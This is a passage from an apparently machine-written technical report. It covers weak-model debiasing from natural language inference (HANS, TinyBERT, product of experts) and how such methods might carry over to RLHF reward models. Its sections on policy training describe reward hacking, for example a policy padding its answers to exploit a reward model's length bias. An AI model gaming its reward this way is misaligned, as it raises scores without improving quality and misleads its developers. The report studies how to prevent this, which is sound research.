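# Using weak models to remove unknown shortcuts from reward models

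## Shortcuts in classifiers and in reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that estimates how good people would find the response. AI developers train reward models on human comparisons of responses and then use them to train chatbots. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The scores can rise for the wrong reasons. If people mostly picked the longer of two answers in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the chatbot then learns to write needlessly long answers.

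Length here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the labellers set out to measure. Shortcuts are common in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognize cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach. Ordinary tests miss this, the paper explains, because developers usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so grass predicts cows equally well in both. A classifier that has learned "grass" can then get the same score as one that has learned "cow", and only data that differ systematically from the training set will distinguish them.

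Around 2020, natural language inference researchers worked out how to train models to avoid shortcuts that nobody had identified. Whether their method can also remove such shortcuts from a reward model depends on how similar the two settings are.

### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). Crowd workers wrote much of the training data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how a worker saw a premise, such as an image caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are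 at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one adds that she sells the sticks to provide for her family. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The label of that last sentence is easy to guess from its wording. Negating a sentence is an easy way to contradict it, and enough workers did this that words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. A classifier that has learned this can label such a pair without using the premise. The shortcut comes from the mix of examples, so it can arise even when every label is correct. Deleting the examples that exhibit it may not fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, creating a new shortcut in which "no" is a sign that the pair is not a contradiction.

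Classifiers can use word overlap as a shortcut for predicting entailment, just as they can use negation to predict contradiction. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and a classifier that predicts entailment whenever this happens will be right. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the same rule wrongly predicts entailment. In the training set of MNLI, a large NLI dataset covering several genres of text, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (such as "I don't care" and "I care"), so a classifier could keep the overlap rule and handle these exceptions with a rule about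 negation.

A test set with the same eight-to-one mix would barely penalize the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, meaning a test on which a particular shortcut must give the wrong answer in a known portion of the cases. HANS covers three versions of the rule: the hypothesis reuses words of the premise in any order, is an unbroken stretch of the premise, or is a complete grammatical unit within it. For each version, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule succeeds and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. A classifier that follows the rule always answers "entailment", so it gets every pair right in one half of HANS and every pair wrong in the other. A classifier that works out who did what to whom should do well on both halves. To try to rule out other reasons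 for failure, they excluded implausible sentences, such as one in which a book reads a student, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in the relevant constructions.

Building HANS required already suspecting word overlap, and most datasets have had no such scrutiny. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) calls a bias unknown when the information about it is too imprecise to pick out the examples it affects. This report calls such a bias an unknown shortcut. Both that paper and *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a deliberately weak model to find the shortcuts, then training a stronger model to learn less from the examples the weak one already gets right.

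### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the chosen one $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a score $r(x,y)$. The quantity that matters in training is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

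$$m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r).$$

The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge picks $y_c$ over $y_r$ to the sigmoid of the margin, $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Training then maximizes the probability of the choices that people actually made, which amounts to minimizing

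$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

averaged over all pairs. At a margin of zero the model is guessing and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. A margin of 2 brings it down to 0.13, and a margin of −2, a fairly confident mistake, costs 2.13. Only differences count: adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss where it was.

Training a reward model on preference pairs is binary classification, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) frames it that way. The input is a pair of responses, the label records which one the annotator chose, and the margin serves as the classifier's logit, the raw score that the sigmoid converts into a probability. A reward model can therefore learn shortcuts for the same reason an NLI classifier can.

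Response length is the best-studied case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu et al., 2023) reports how often the longer response was the chosen one in three preference datasets: 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, 59.6% in a set built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. These imbalances are far milder than the one for word overlap in MNLI, but they are enough to lower the loss. If a model's only information about an RLCD pair is which response is longer, it minimizes its loss by giving the longer one a 63.1% chance of being chosen. This corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.631/0.369) \approx 0.54$ in favor of length and reduces the average loss from 0.693 to 0.658. The gain is small, but it requires no understanding of the text. A real reward model scores responses one at a time, so it has to express this tendency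 as a score that rises with length, and the training pairs don't determine that score at lengths they don't contain.

Length is less clearly a shortcut than negation because, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, a longer answer may well be more informative. It is therefore not obvious that a reward model should ignore length. Length is a shortcut when the model gives a higher score for extra words that add nothing.

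*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes RM-Bench, a challenge set for reward models. Its builders had a language model rewrite detailed, formatted responses in plainer styles. The Hard split pairs a better response in a plainer style with a worse one that is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that favors length or formatting will tend to fail on these pairs, much as the overlap rule fails on half of HANS. Like HANS, RM-Bench works because someone had already identified the shortcut.

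### Training a policy against the score

An NLI classifier is finished once it is accurate. A reward model's main job only begins then, because developers use its scores to train a policy, the language model whose responses they want to improve. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers, and looks for the policy that maximizes

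$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, equal to $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely produces. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty as of 2026. The main reason, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from giving one high-scoring answer repeatedly.

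This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the constant needed to make probabilities sum to one. For each prompt, the expression to minimize becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is smallest, namely zero, when its two distributions coincide. Hence

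$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Nobody computes this policy directly, because $Z$ sums over every possible response, so reinforcement learning approximates it. The target policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by an exponential of the response's score.

The exponential can turn a mild shortcut into a strong one. For two responses to the same prompt, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between them by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the gap in their scores. Suppose the reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses 0.54 higher, as in the RLCD calculation, which corresponds to a 63 to 37 preference for the longer response in the data. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model produces both responses equally often, the optimal policy produces the longer one more than 200 times as often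 as the shorter.

The KL penalty also does not specifically discourage length. A policy that sampled only from the longest one percent of the reference model's responses to each prompt would have a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 0.46 points of score. If the long responses score more than 0.46 above the average, training favors this policy over the reference model, whatever the extra words contain.

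### Who chooses the inputs

A classifier's outputs do not affect which inputs it receives. An NLI classifier that relies on word overlap will mislabel some sentence pairs, but only as often as such pairs occur in its input. With a reward model, the policy generates the inputs, and training pushes it toward the ones that score highest.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, have names for the two sets of inputs involved. The audit distribution is the fixed collection of prompts and responses on which somebody tests the reward model. A benchmark can serve as one, and so can a sample of the reference model's own answers. The policy-induced distribution is what comes out of the policy: draw a prompt from the distribution of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, then let the policy answer it, so that

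$$\mu_\pi(x,y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

Substituting the optimal policy into this expression introduces the score $r$ into the formula for the reward model's own inputs, which does not happen in NLI.

The reward model's score contains errors, so it can be written as the true quality of a response plus an error, $r = R + e$. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$, which is what optimizing the true quality would give, times $\exp(e/\beta)$. This second factor makes responses that the reward model overrates more frequent and those it underrates less frequent, exponentially in the size of the error. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score this way without improving the true quality, or while making it worse. For example, a policy may pad its answers because the reward model gives higher scores to longer ones.

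*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the problem as distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting model's responses, but then has to score those of a policy that moves further from the starting model as training continues. More comparisons of the starting model's responses would not solve this. Even with unlimited data, the reward model would only learn the best fit to human preferences on those responses. Unless it can represent those preferences exactly, the best fit on the policy's later responses will generally be different.

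Researchers designed weak-model debiasing for classifiers. The weak model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, so it can expose a shortcut only to the extent that the shortcut helps predict those labels. A policy being optimized against a reward model searches among responses that nobody has labelled, and it may find features that hardly varied in the original pairs. It is an open question whether a method that doesn't require identifying the shortcut can still remove it when the inputs come from the policy.

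## How weak models expose unnamed shortcuts in natural language inference

Weak-model debiasing first trains a weak model, then uses its predictions when training a stronger one, called the main model. In most of the experiments below, the main model is BERT-base, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Four ways to make a model weak

One way to make a model weak is to limit its training data. Utama and colleagues train a second copy of BERT on 2,000 of MNLI's 392,000 training pairs, for three epochs (passes over the sample). For an easier task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing, 500 examples and four epochs were enough. They chose these numbers using only the training data. The weak model had to correctly classify 60 to 70% of the training examples it had not seen, and assign a probability above 0.9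 to more than 90% of its predictions.

The weak model needs to be confident, even though it is wrong a third of the time, because its confidence determines how much it influences the main model. A copy trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples gave most of its predictions a probability of around 0.4, barely above the one third expected from random guessing among three labels. Such a model would mark hardly any examples as easy. Training for several epochs on fewer examples made the model overconfident, as intended.

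Sanh and colleagues limit the model's size instead. They train their weak model, TinyBERT, on all of MNLI. TinyBERT is a two-layer variant of BERT with 4 million parameters. It reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI's development set (examples held out from training), compared with 84% for BERT-base.

In both of these approaches the weak model is finished before the main model's training starts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train the two together. For MNLI they pair BERT with a much smaller model that works largely from the words in the two sentences and ignores their order. The training loss is

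$$\ell_{\text{both}} + 0.2\,\ell_{\text{small}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{both}}$ is the loss of the two models' combined prediction and $\ell_{\text{small}}$ is the loss of the small model on its own. A simple pattern lowers both terms if the small model learns it and only one term if BERT does, so training tends to put simple patterns in the small model. Complex patterns go to BERT because the small model cannot represent them. A further constraint discourages the two from using the same information, though on MNLI it hardly matters: HANS accuracy is 64.4% with it and 64.3% without.

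In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach a small classifier, or head, to the third of BERT's twelve layers instead of using a separate weak model. They chose a low layer on the grounds that the lower layers mostly encode words and syntax. The head has about half a million parameters, and they train it at the same time as BERT. It also computes a weight for each word, which reflects how much the head relies on that word. They add random noise to BERT's representation of the heavily weighted words, which makes it harder for the later layers to use them.

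### Evidence that weak models learn shortcuts

To see what a model learns first, Utama and colleagues planted a shortcut in MNLI by putting a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the examples, with 0 standing for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. Depending on the run, the digit matched the correct label in 60, 70, 80 or 90% of these examples. They then tested BERT on two sets of sentence pairs that differed only in the digit, which was always right in one set and always wrong in the other. Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT was ignoring the sentences and answering from the digit, scoring 100% on the set with the right digits and almost 0% on the set with the wrong ones.

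A digit in front of a sentence is a very easy shortcut, so this result does not settle what happens with natural ones. Ten weak models, each trained on a different random sample of MNLI, scored 79 to 85% on the development pairs that a simple hand-built classifier gets right using only word overlap, and 56 to 59% on the rest. When the pairs were divided using a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, the weak models scored 72 to 77% on those it gets right and 48 to 50% on the rest. These ranges exclude one run that learned nothing and stayed at 33%, a failure that is easy to notice and a run that is easy to repeat. The weak models therefore rely on both kinds of shortcut, consistently across samples. They also get about half of the hard pairs right, well above the third expected by chance. Other shortcuts may account for some of that, but some of it may be genuine inference.

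TinyBERT relies on shortcuts even more heavily. On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, it labels 99.8% of pairs correctly when the overlap rule gives the right answer and 0.4% when it doesn't. Sanh and colleagues also sorted by hand 1,000 MNLI training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. In one, the premise describes Jon standing in silence and observing a scout, and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything." The correct label is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction. In another 51% of the examples it had predicted entailment, and in most of those the two sentences shared five or more words.

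The categories came from earlier research, so the breakdown mostly confirms that TinyBERT finds shortcuts people had already found. The overlap figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many MNLI pairs share five words in general, which the breakdown does not include. Reading the errors also revealed a pattern outside these categories, which the paper leaves for later work. Words of negative sentiment in the hypothesis, such as "dull" and "boring", often went with a prediction of contradiction. This is a small example of a weak model exposing a shortcut nobody had asked about, but a person had to read the errors to identify it because the training method does not produce a description of the shortcut.

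### Training the main model against the weak one

For a given example, let $p_j$ and $q_j$ be the probabilities that the main model and the weak model give to label $j$, and let $c$ be the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_c$. Utama and colleagues use their weak model in three existing alternatives, which they and other researchers had developed for shortcuts they could name.

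Example reweighting multiplies the loss by the probability that the weak model leaves for the wrong labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-q_c)\,\log p_c.$$

When the weak model gives the correct label a probability $q_c$ of 0.95, the example gets a twentieth of its normal weight. Ghaddar and colleagues reduce the weight to $1-q_c$ only if $q_c$ exceeds 0.8, and otherwise leave it at 1. They also use BERT's predictions to reweight the head's loss. When BERT gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, they multiply the head's loss on that example by that probability, which keeps the head focused on examples that are easy for BERT.

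Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and trains on the result:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{p_c\,q_c}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}.$$

Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. Only the main model changes during this training, and afterwards it works alone. Sanh and colleagues explain the effect with the two-label case. Let $u$ be the main model's logit for the correct label and $v$ the weak model's. The loss is $-\log\sigma(u+v)$, and its slope with respect to $u$ has size $1-\sigma(u+v)$. This number measures how hard the example pushes the main model toward the correct label. The three cases they distinguish look like this with some convenient values filled in:

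| Weak model | $v$ | Push when the main model is undecided ($u=0$) | Push when the main model is right and confident ($u=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

When the weak model is unsure, the push is the same as in ordinary training. When it is confident and right, the main model learns almost nothing from the example. When it is confident and wrong, the example keeps pushing the main model even after the main model has the right answer, because the main model has to outweigh the weak model's error. Reweighting has no such effect, and in the bottom right cell it would give a push of 0.007, as in ordinary training.

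Under the same formula, the loss over a group of examples that look alike to both models is lowest when $u+v$ equals the true log-odds of the label, so the main model learns the true log-odds minus $v$. Take the MNLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, which gives log-odds of $\ln(2158/261) \approx 2.1$ in favor of entailment. If the weak model has learned exactly these log-odds, the main model learns zero, and overlap no longer affects its predictions. If the weak model is overconfident and gives entailment 95% (log-odds of 2.9), the main model learns −0.8 and treats overlap as mild evidence against entailment. Product of experts therefore removes a shortcut cleanly only if the weak model is about as confident as it is accurate, and the weak models of Utama and colleagues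 are overconfident by design.

There is a second condition, which Clark and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule. Suppose one model works from features $x_1$ and the other from features $x_2$. If the two sets of features are independent of each other once the label $y$ is known, then

$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x_1)\,P(y \mid x_2)}{P(y)},$$

and multiplying the two predictions (with a correction for how common each label is) gives the right answer. If both models use the same clue, the product counts it twice, and training will remove it from one of them. Their constraint on the joint training exploits this.

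Confidence regularization changes the target instead of the weight. It first trains a third model, the teacher, in the ordinary way on all the data. The main model then learns to match the teacher's probabilities $t_j$, after a step that flattens them where the weak model does well:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j s_j \log p_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-q_c}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-q_c}}.$$

If the teacher assigns the three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the weak model assigns 90% to the correct label, the target becomes 40%, 30% and 30%. The main model still trains on every example and learns which label is correct, but training doesn't reward it for high confidence on examples that were easy for the weak model.

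All three methods reduce what the main model can learn from most of the data. Utama and colleagues soften this with annealing, which makes the weak model less confident as training goes on. At step $t$ of $T$ they replace $q_j$ with

$$\frac{q_j^{\,\alpha_t}}{\sum_k q_k^{\,\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-(1-a)\,\frac{t}{T}.$$

With their setting of $a = 0.8$, a weak-model probability of 0.95 on the correct label falls to 0.90 by the end of training, which doubles the example's weight under reweighting from 0.05 to 0.10. If $a$ is zero, the weak model's predictions end up uniform and the last stage is the same as ordinary training. Sanh and colleagues get a similar effect by adding the ordinary loss, multiplied by 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss throughout training.

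### Gains on challenge sets and losses elsewhere

Besides MNLI and HANS, most of this work uses two other pairs of datasets. QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora, and its challenge set, PAWS, contains question pairs that share their words but may differ in meaning. In FEVER, the task is to judge whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, and in its symmetric test set, guessing from the claim's wording gives no advantage. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares the results for BERT-base, including those of its own method, which the next part of this section explains. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the three rows for Utama and colleagues include annealing.

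| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Utama and colleagues, reweighting | 82.3 | 69.7 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Utama and colleagues, product of experts | 81.9 | 66.8 | 86.1 | 56.3 |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularization | 84.3 | 67.1 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Sanh and colleagues, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 67.9 | 88.0 | 46.4 |
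| Ghaddar and colleagues | 83.2 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 82.7 | 72.6 | 86.8 | 58.1 |

Every method does better than ordinary training on the challenge sets and worse on the original ones. The trade-off is large on QQP, where the three methods that gained more than 20 points on PAWS lost 4 to 6 points, while the others gained 9 to 13 and lost 1 to 3. Averages also hide which questions the losses affect. Utama and colleagues report separate F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for duplicate and non-duplicate questions. Reweighting without annealing raised the score for non-duplicates in PAWS from 17.6 to 69.9, but lowered the score for duplicates in ordinary QQP data from 87.9 to 75.7. On FEVER, however, annealed reweighting raised accuracy on both sets, from 85.6 to 87.1% on the original data and from 63.1 to 65.5% on the symmetric set.

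When earlier work applied the same three losses with a hand-built model of the word-overlap shortcut, BERT scored between 67.9 and 69.2% on HANS. With the weak model, which does not require the shortcut to be specified, BERT scores between 66.8 and 69.7%. Leaving the shortcut unspecified therefore lowers HANS accuracy by at most about two points. The joint training of Clark and colleagues has smaller effects on both benchmarks, raising HANS accuracy from 61.0 to 64.4% and lowering ordinary MNLI accuracy from 84.3 to 83.3%.

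Using TinyBERT as the weak model left much of the problem unsolved. Product of experts without the ordinary loss raised BERT's accuracy on the half of HANS where the overlap rule fails from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on the other half from 98.1% to 81.1% and on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding the ordinary loss brought MNLI accuracy back up to 83.3%, but accuracy where the rule fails dropped to 41.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing between HANS's two answers. HANS accuracy also varied widely, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points over six runs.

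Success also depends on the version of the overlap rule. Jeon and colleagues' model, which has the best HANS score in the table, gets 83.7% of the counterexamples right when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. It gets only 26.4% right when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 45.2% when it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. Weak models may also help most against word overlap. On a harder part of MNLI, made of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the accuracy of Sanh and colleagues' model barely changed, going from 77.0% to 76.5% with pure product of experts and to 77.6% with the ordinary loss added.

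All of these challenge sets target shortcuts that researchers had already described, so the experiments only simulate unknown shortcuts. Testing on other datasets with different quirks is fairer. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four further NLI datasets. Confidence regularization aimed at word overlap helped on two of them and hurt slightly on the other two. With the weak model, it helped on all four, by 1.1 points on average. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the weak model covers more than word overlap. Sanh and colleagues had more mixed results with product of experts after training on SNLI, an older NLI dataset. Scores rose by 4.4 points on SciTail but fell by 6.1 on the diagnostic set of the GLUE benchmark.

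These methods also have settings to tune, and a shortcut that is really unknown has no challenge set to tune them on. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned theirs on the challenge sets. Clark and colleagues set the weight of 0.2 using development sets drawn from the same source as their challenge sets, though not from HANS. Both groups acknowledge the problem and try to limit it by using one setting for all tasks. The confidence and accuracy conditions of Utama and colleagues avoid it because they need only training data.

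### What has to be true for this to work

The method assumes that the weak model has not learned the task itself, that the training data contain counterexamples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and that models learn shortcuts before they learn the task. Each assumption can fail, and researchers have tested each to some extent.

The method fails most clearly when the weak model is too strong. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger and larger models, from 4.4 million to 41.4 million parameters. At first this improved accuracy on HANS, with a small loss on MNLI. With the largest model, BERT reached 97% accuracy on the HANS examples where the overlap rule fails, but only 3% on those where it succeeds. Its accuracy on MNLI fell to 28%, below the 33% expected from random guessing. The HANS scores show that BERT was answering "not entailment" nearly every time rather than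 learning to resist overlap.

Their explanation is that a stronger weak model is confident and right on more examples, which then contribute little to the main model's training, while its few confident errors have a large effect. The log-odds calculation above is consistent with this. If the weak model has learned the task, the main model does best by correcting the weak model's overconfidence, which can mean favoring the wrong label on easy examples. This explains a score below chance better than a lack of training signal would.

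Clark and colleagues ran into the same problem. Before settling on joint training, they tried a simpler procedure: training the small model alone, freezing it, and then training the large one against it. This always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They had deliberately picked small models that do well on their own, and they suspect that these had learned far more than the shortcut. TinyBERT at 67% worked under much the same procedure, so weak models go from useful to harmful somewhere between TinyBERT and the small models Clark and colleagues used, and nobody has a formula for where.

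The head on BERT's third layer also learns more than the shortcuts it is meant to capture. Ghaddar and colleagues give the example of "well his knees were bothering him yeah" and "He was in tip-top condition", a contradiction with no negation and hardly any shared words. The head gave the correct label a probability of 0.77. When they changed the head's training to give less weight to examples that were still hard for BERT itself, that probability fell to about zero, and BERT's answer became correct. Leaving out this reweighting lowered HANS accuracy from 71.2% to 64.6% and MNLI accuracy by 1.7 points. They conclude that training a model to use only the shortcuts is as challenging as training the robust one.

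Jeon and colleagues traced part of the problem to the standard three-label loss. They compared weak models trained to choose among the three labels with ones trained on a yes-or-no question, such as entailment or not. The three-label models became confident later on examples that a shortcut solves and sooner on examples that contradict it, which is the opposite of what a weak model should do. So they trained one yes-or-no weak model per label and made each focus on the easy examples of its own label. This raised HANS accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6%. Switching to yes-or-no questions adds nothing on QQP, which already has only two labels, as a preference pair does.

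Another way to keep the weak model from learning the task is to withhold part of the input. *DBR* (2025) does this in part. It trains a one-layer network on little data and on input made up mostly of shortcut words, and reports better results on HANS and symmetric FEVER with no loss on the original data. A model that sees only the hypothesis cannot do inference. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) used such a model on SNLI, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, from 89.3 to 89.1%. The main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9 to 45.0%, which is close to the 45.8% expected of a perfect classifier, since the hypothesis-only model is right 45.8% of the time. On MNLI, however, Clark and colleagues found that training against a hypothesis-only model cut ordinary accuracy from 84.3 to 76.9%. Restricting the input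 evidently does not guarantee that ordinary accuracy will hold up, and it requires some idea of where the shortcut is.

Only counterexamples, where the shortcut gives the wrong label, distinguish the shortcut from the task. Sanh and colleagues added a label code in front of the hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often the code was correct. Once it was correct in at least 60% of cases, ordinary training deteriorated faster than product of experts. As the figure approached 100%, product of experts also deteriorated because it had too few counterexamples to learn from. If a shortcut is always correct, reweighting the same examples cannot reveal it, because none of them are counterexamples.

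The weak model can be confidently wrong on mislabelled examples as well as on counterexamples to the shortcut, and product of experts gives the most weight to such errors. Sanh and colleagues compared TinyBERT's confident errors with an earlier classification of training examples and found them among the hard-to-learn examples, a significant share of which earlier work had found to be mislabelled. The method tolerates this in MNLI, but these experiments do not measure how much label noise it can take before the main model starts learning the noise.

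Some theory supports the idea that models learn shortcuts before real features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of neural network training, the network learns the shortcut faster than the real feature early on. The result is meant for datasets where the shortcut is frequent and gives a stronger signal than the real feature, and a given dataset may not meet these conditions.

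In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) tested how a shortcut's complexity affects when a network learns it. They built artificial data in which one function of the inputs determines the label and another, the shortcut, usually agrees with it, and they could set the complexity of each. When the shortcut was much simpler, the network learned it first and the real function later, as the weak-model method requires. When the two were closer in complexity, the network learned them side by side, and its errors never singled out the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

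Qiu and colleagues then tried two methods, JTT and SPARE, that use a briefly trained network to find counterexamples and give them more weight. They tested these on the harder artificial task and on an image task in which the shortcut was to tell trucks from cars and the real task was to tell cats from dogs. The overlap between the examples the methods picked out and the true counterexamples stayed below 0.5 out of 1. After retraining, accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples was 42 and 53%, where chance is 50%. Qiu and colleagues list the method of Utama and colleagues among those that make the same assumption, but did not test it. Their networks also mostly started from scratch, whereas BERT is extensively pretrained. Still, the difficulty seems general, because a model strong enough to learn a shortcut that is as hard as the task can also learn the task.

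In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, even a shortcut nearly as complex as the real function considerably slowed the learning of that function. This is evidence against the view of Clark and colleagues, who had foreseen such cases but expected them to do less harm because models are less prone to pick up complicated shortcuts.

The reverse problem is that some simple patterns are not shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because reviewers use them to express positive opinions. A negation in an NLI hypothesis, by contrast, has no logical tie to contradiction. A weak model would learn both patterns equally readily, and its predictions would not distinguish them. Training against legitimate patterns may do little damage in practice. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with product of experts against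 ten such word patterns on IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 92.07% to 92.04%, though this was a single run on ordinary test data.

*UNMASK* offers an alternative to the weak model by making shortcuts easier to name. A large language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code. Statistical tests select the patterns that predict a label. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, to check whether the classifier's prediction changes. On MNLI, this method recovered word overlap and negation without human help. It confirmed that BERT relies on nine of the ten selected patterns and that RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained successor, relies on six. It can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style that a weak model might detect.

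With ordinary training, RoBERTa scores 74.5% on HANS, higher than any debiased BERT in the table above. Product of experts with the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava found raises its score to 78.0%. Better pretraining had removed much of the overlap problem before anyone applied a debiasing loss, but it did not do the same for every shortcut. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic", RoBERTa's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 55.7%, about three points below the corresponding figure for BERT.

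## What the same training losses do to preference pairs

A preference pair is an example with two possible labels, so the losses from natural language inference apply almost unchanged. The derivations in this section are this report's own, except where a source is named. They show that the main model learns people's preferences minus the weak model's predictions, which can remove more than the shortcut.

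### The pairwise losses and their common optimum

Let $u$ be the main model's margin on a pair and $v$ the weak model's, so that the weak model gives the chosen response a probability of $\sigma(v)$. Product of experts adds the two margins, and reweighting multiplies the ordinary loss by the probability that the weak model leaves for the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}} = -\log\sigma(u+v), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RW}} = -\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\log\sigma(u).$$

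To see where these lead, take two responses A and B to the same prompt. People prefer A with probability $p$, the weak model gives A probability $q$, and $u$ and $v$ now stand for the score of A minus the score of B. As with classifiers, the average product-of-experts loss is lowest when the combined prediction matches people's preferences, $\sigma(u+v)=p$. Under reweighting, the comparisons that A wins get weight $1-q$ and those that B wins get weight $q$, so the average loss is

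$$-p(1-q)\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\,q\,\log\sigma(-u).$$

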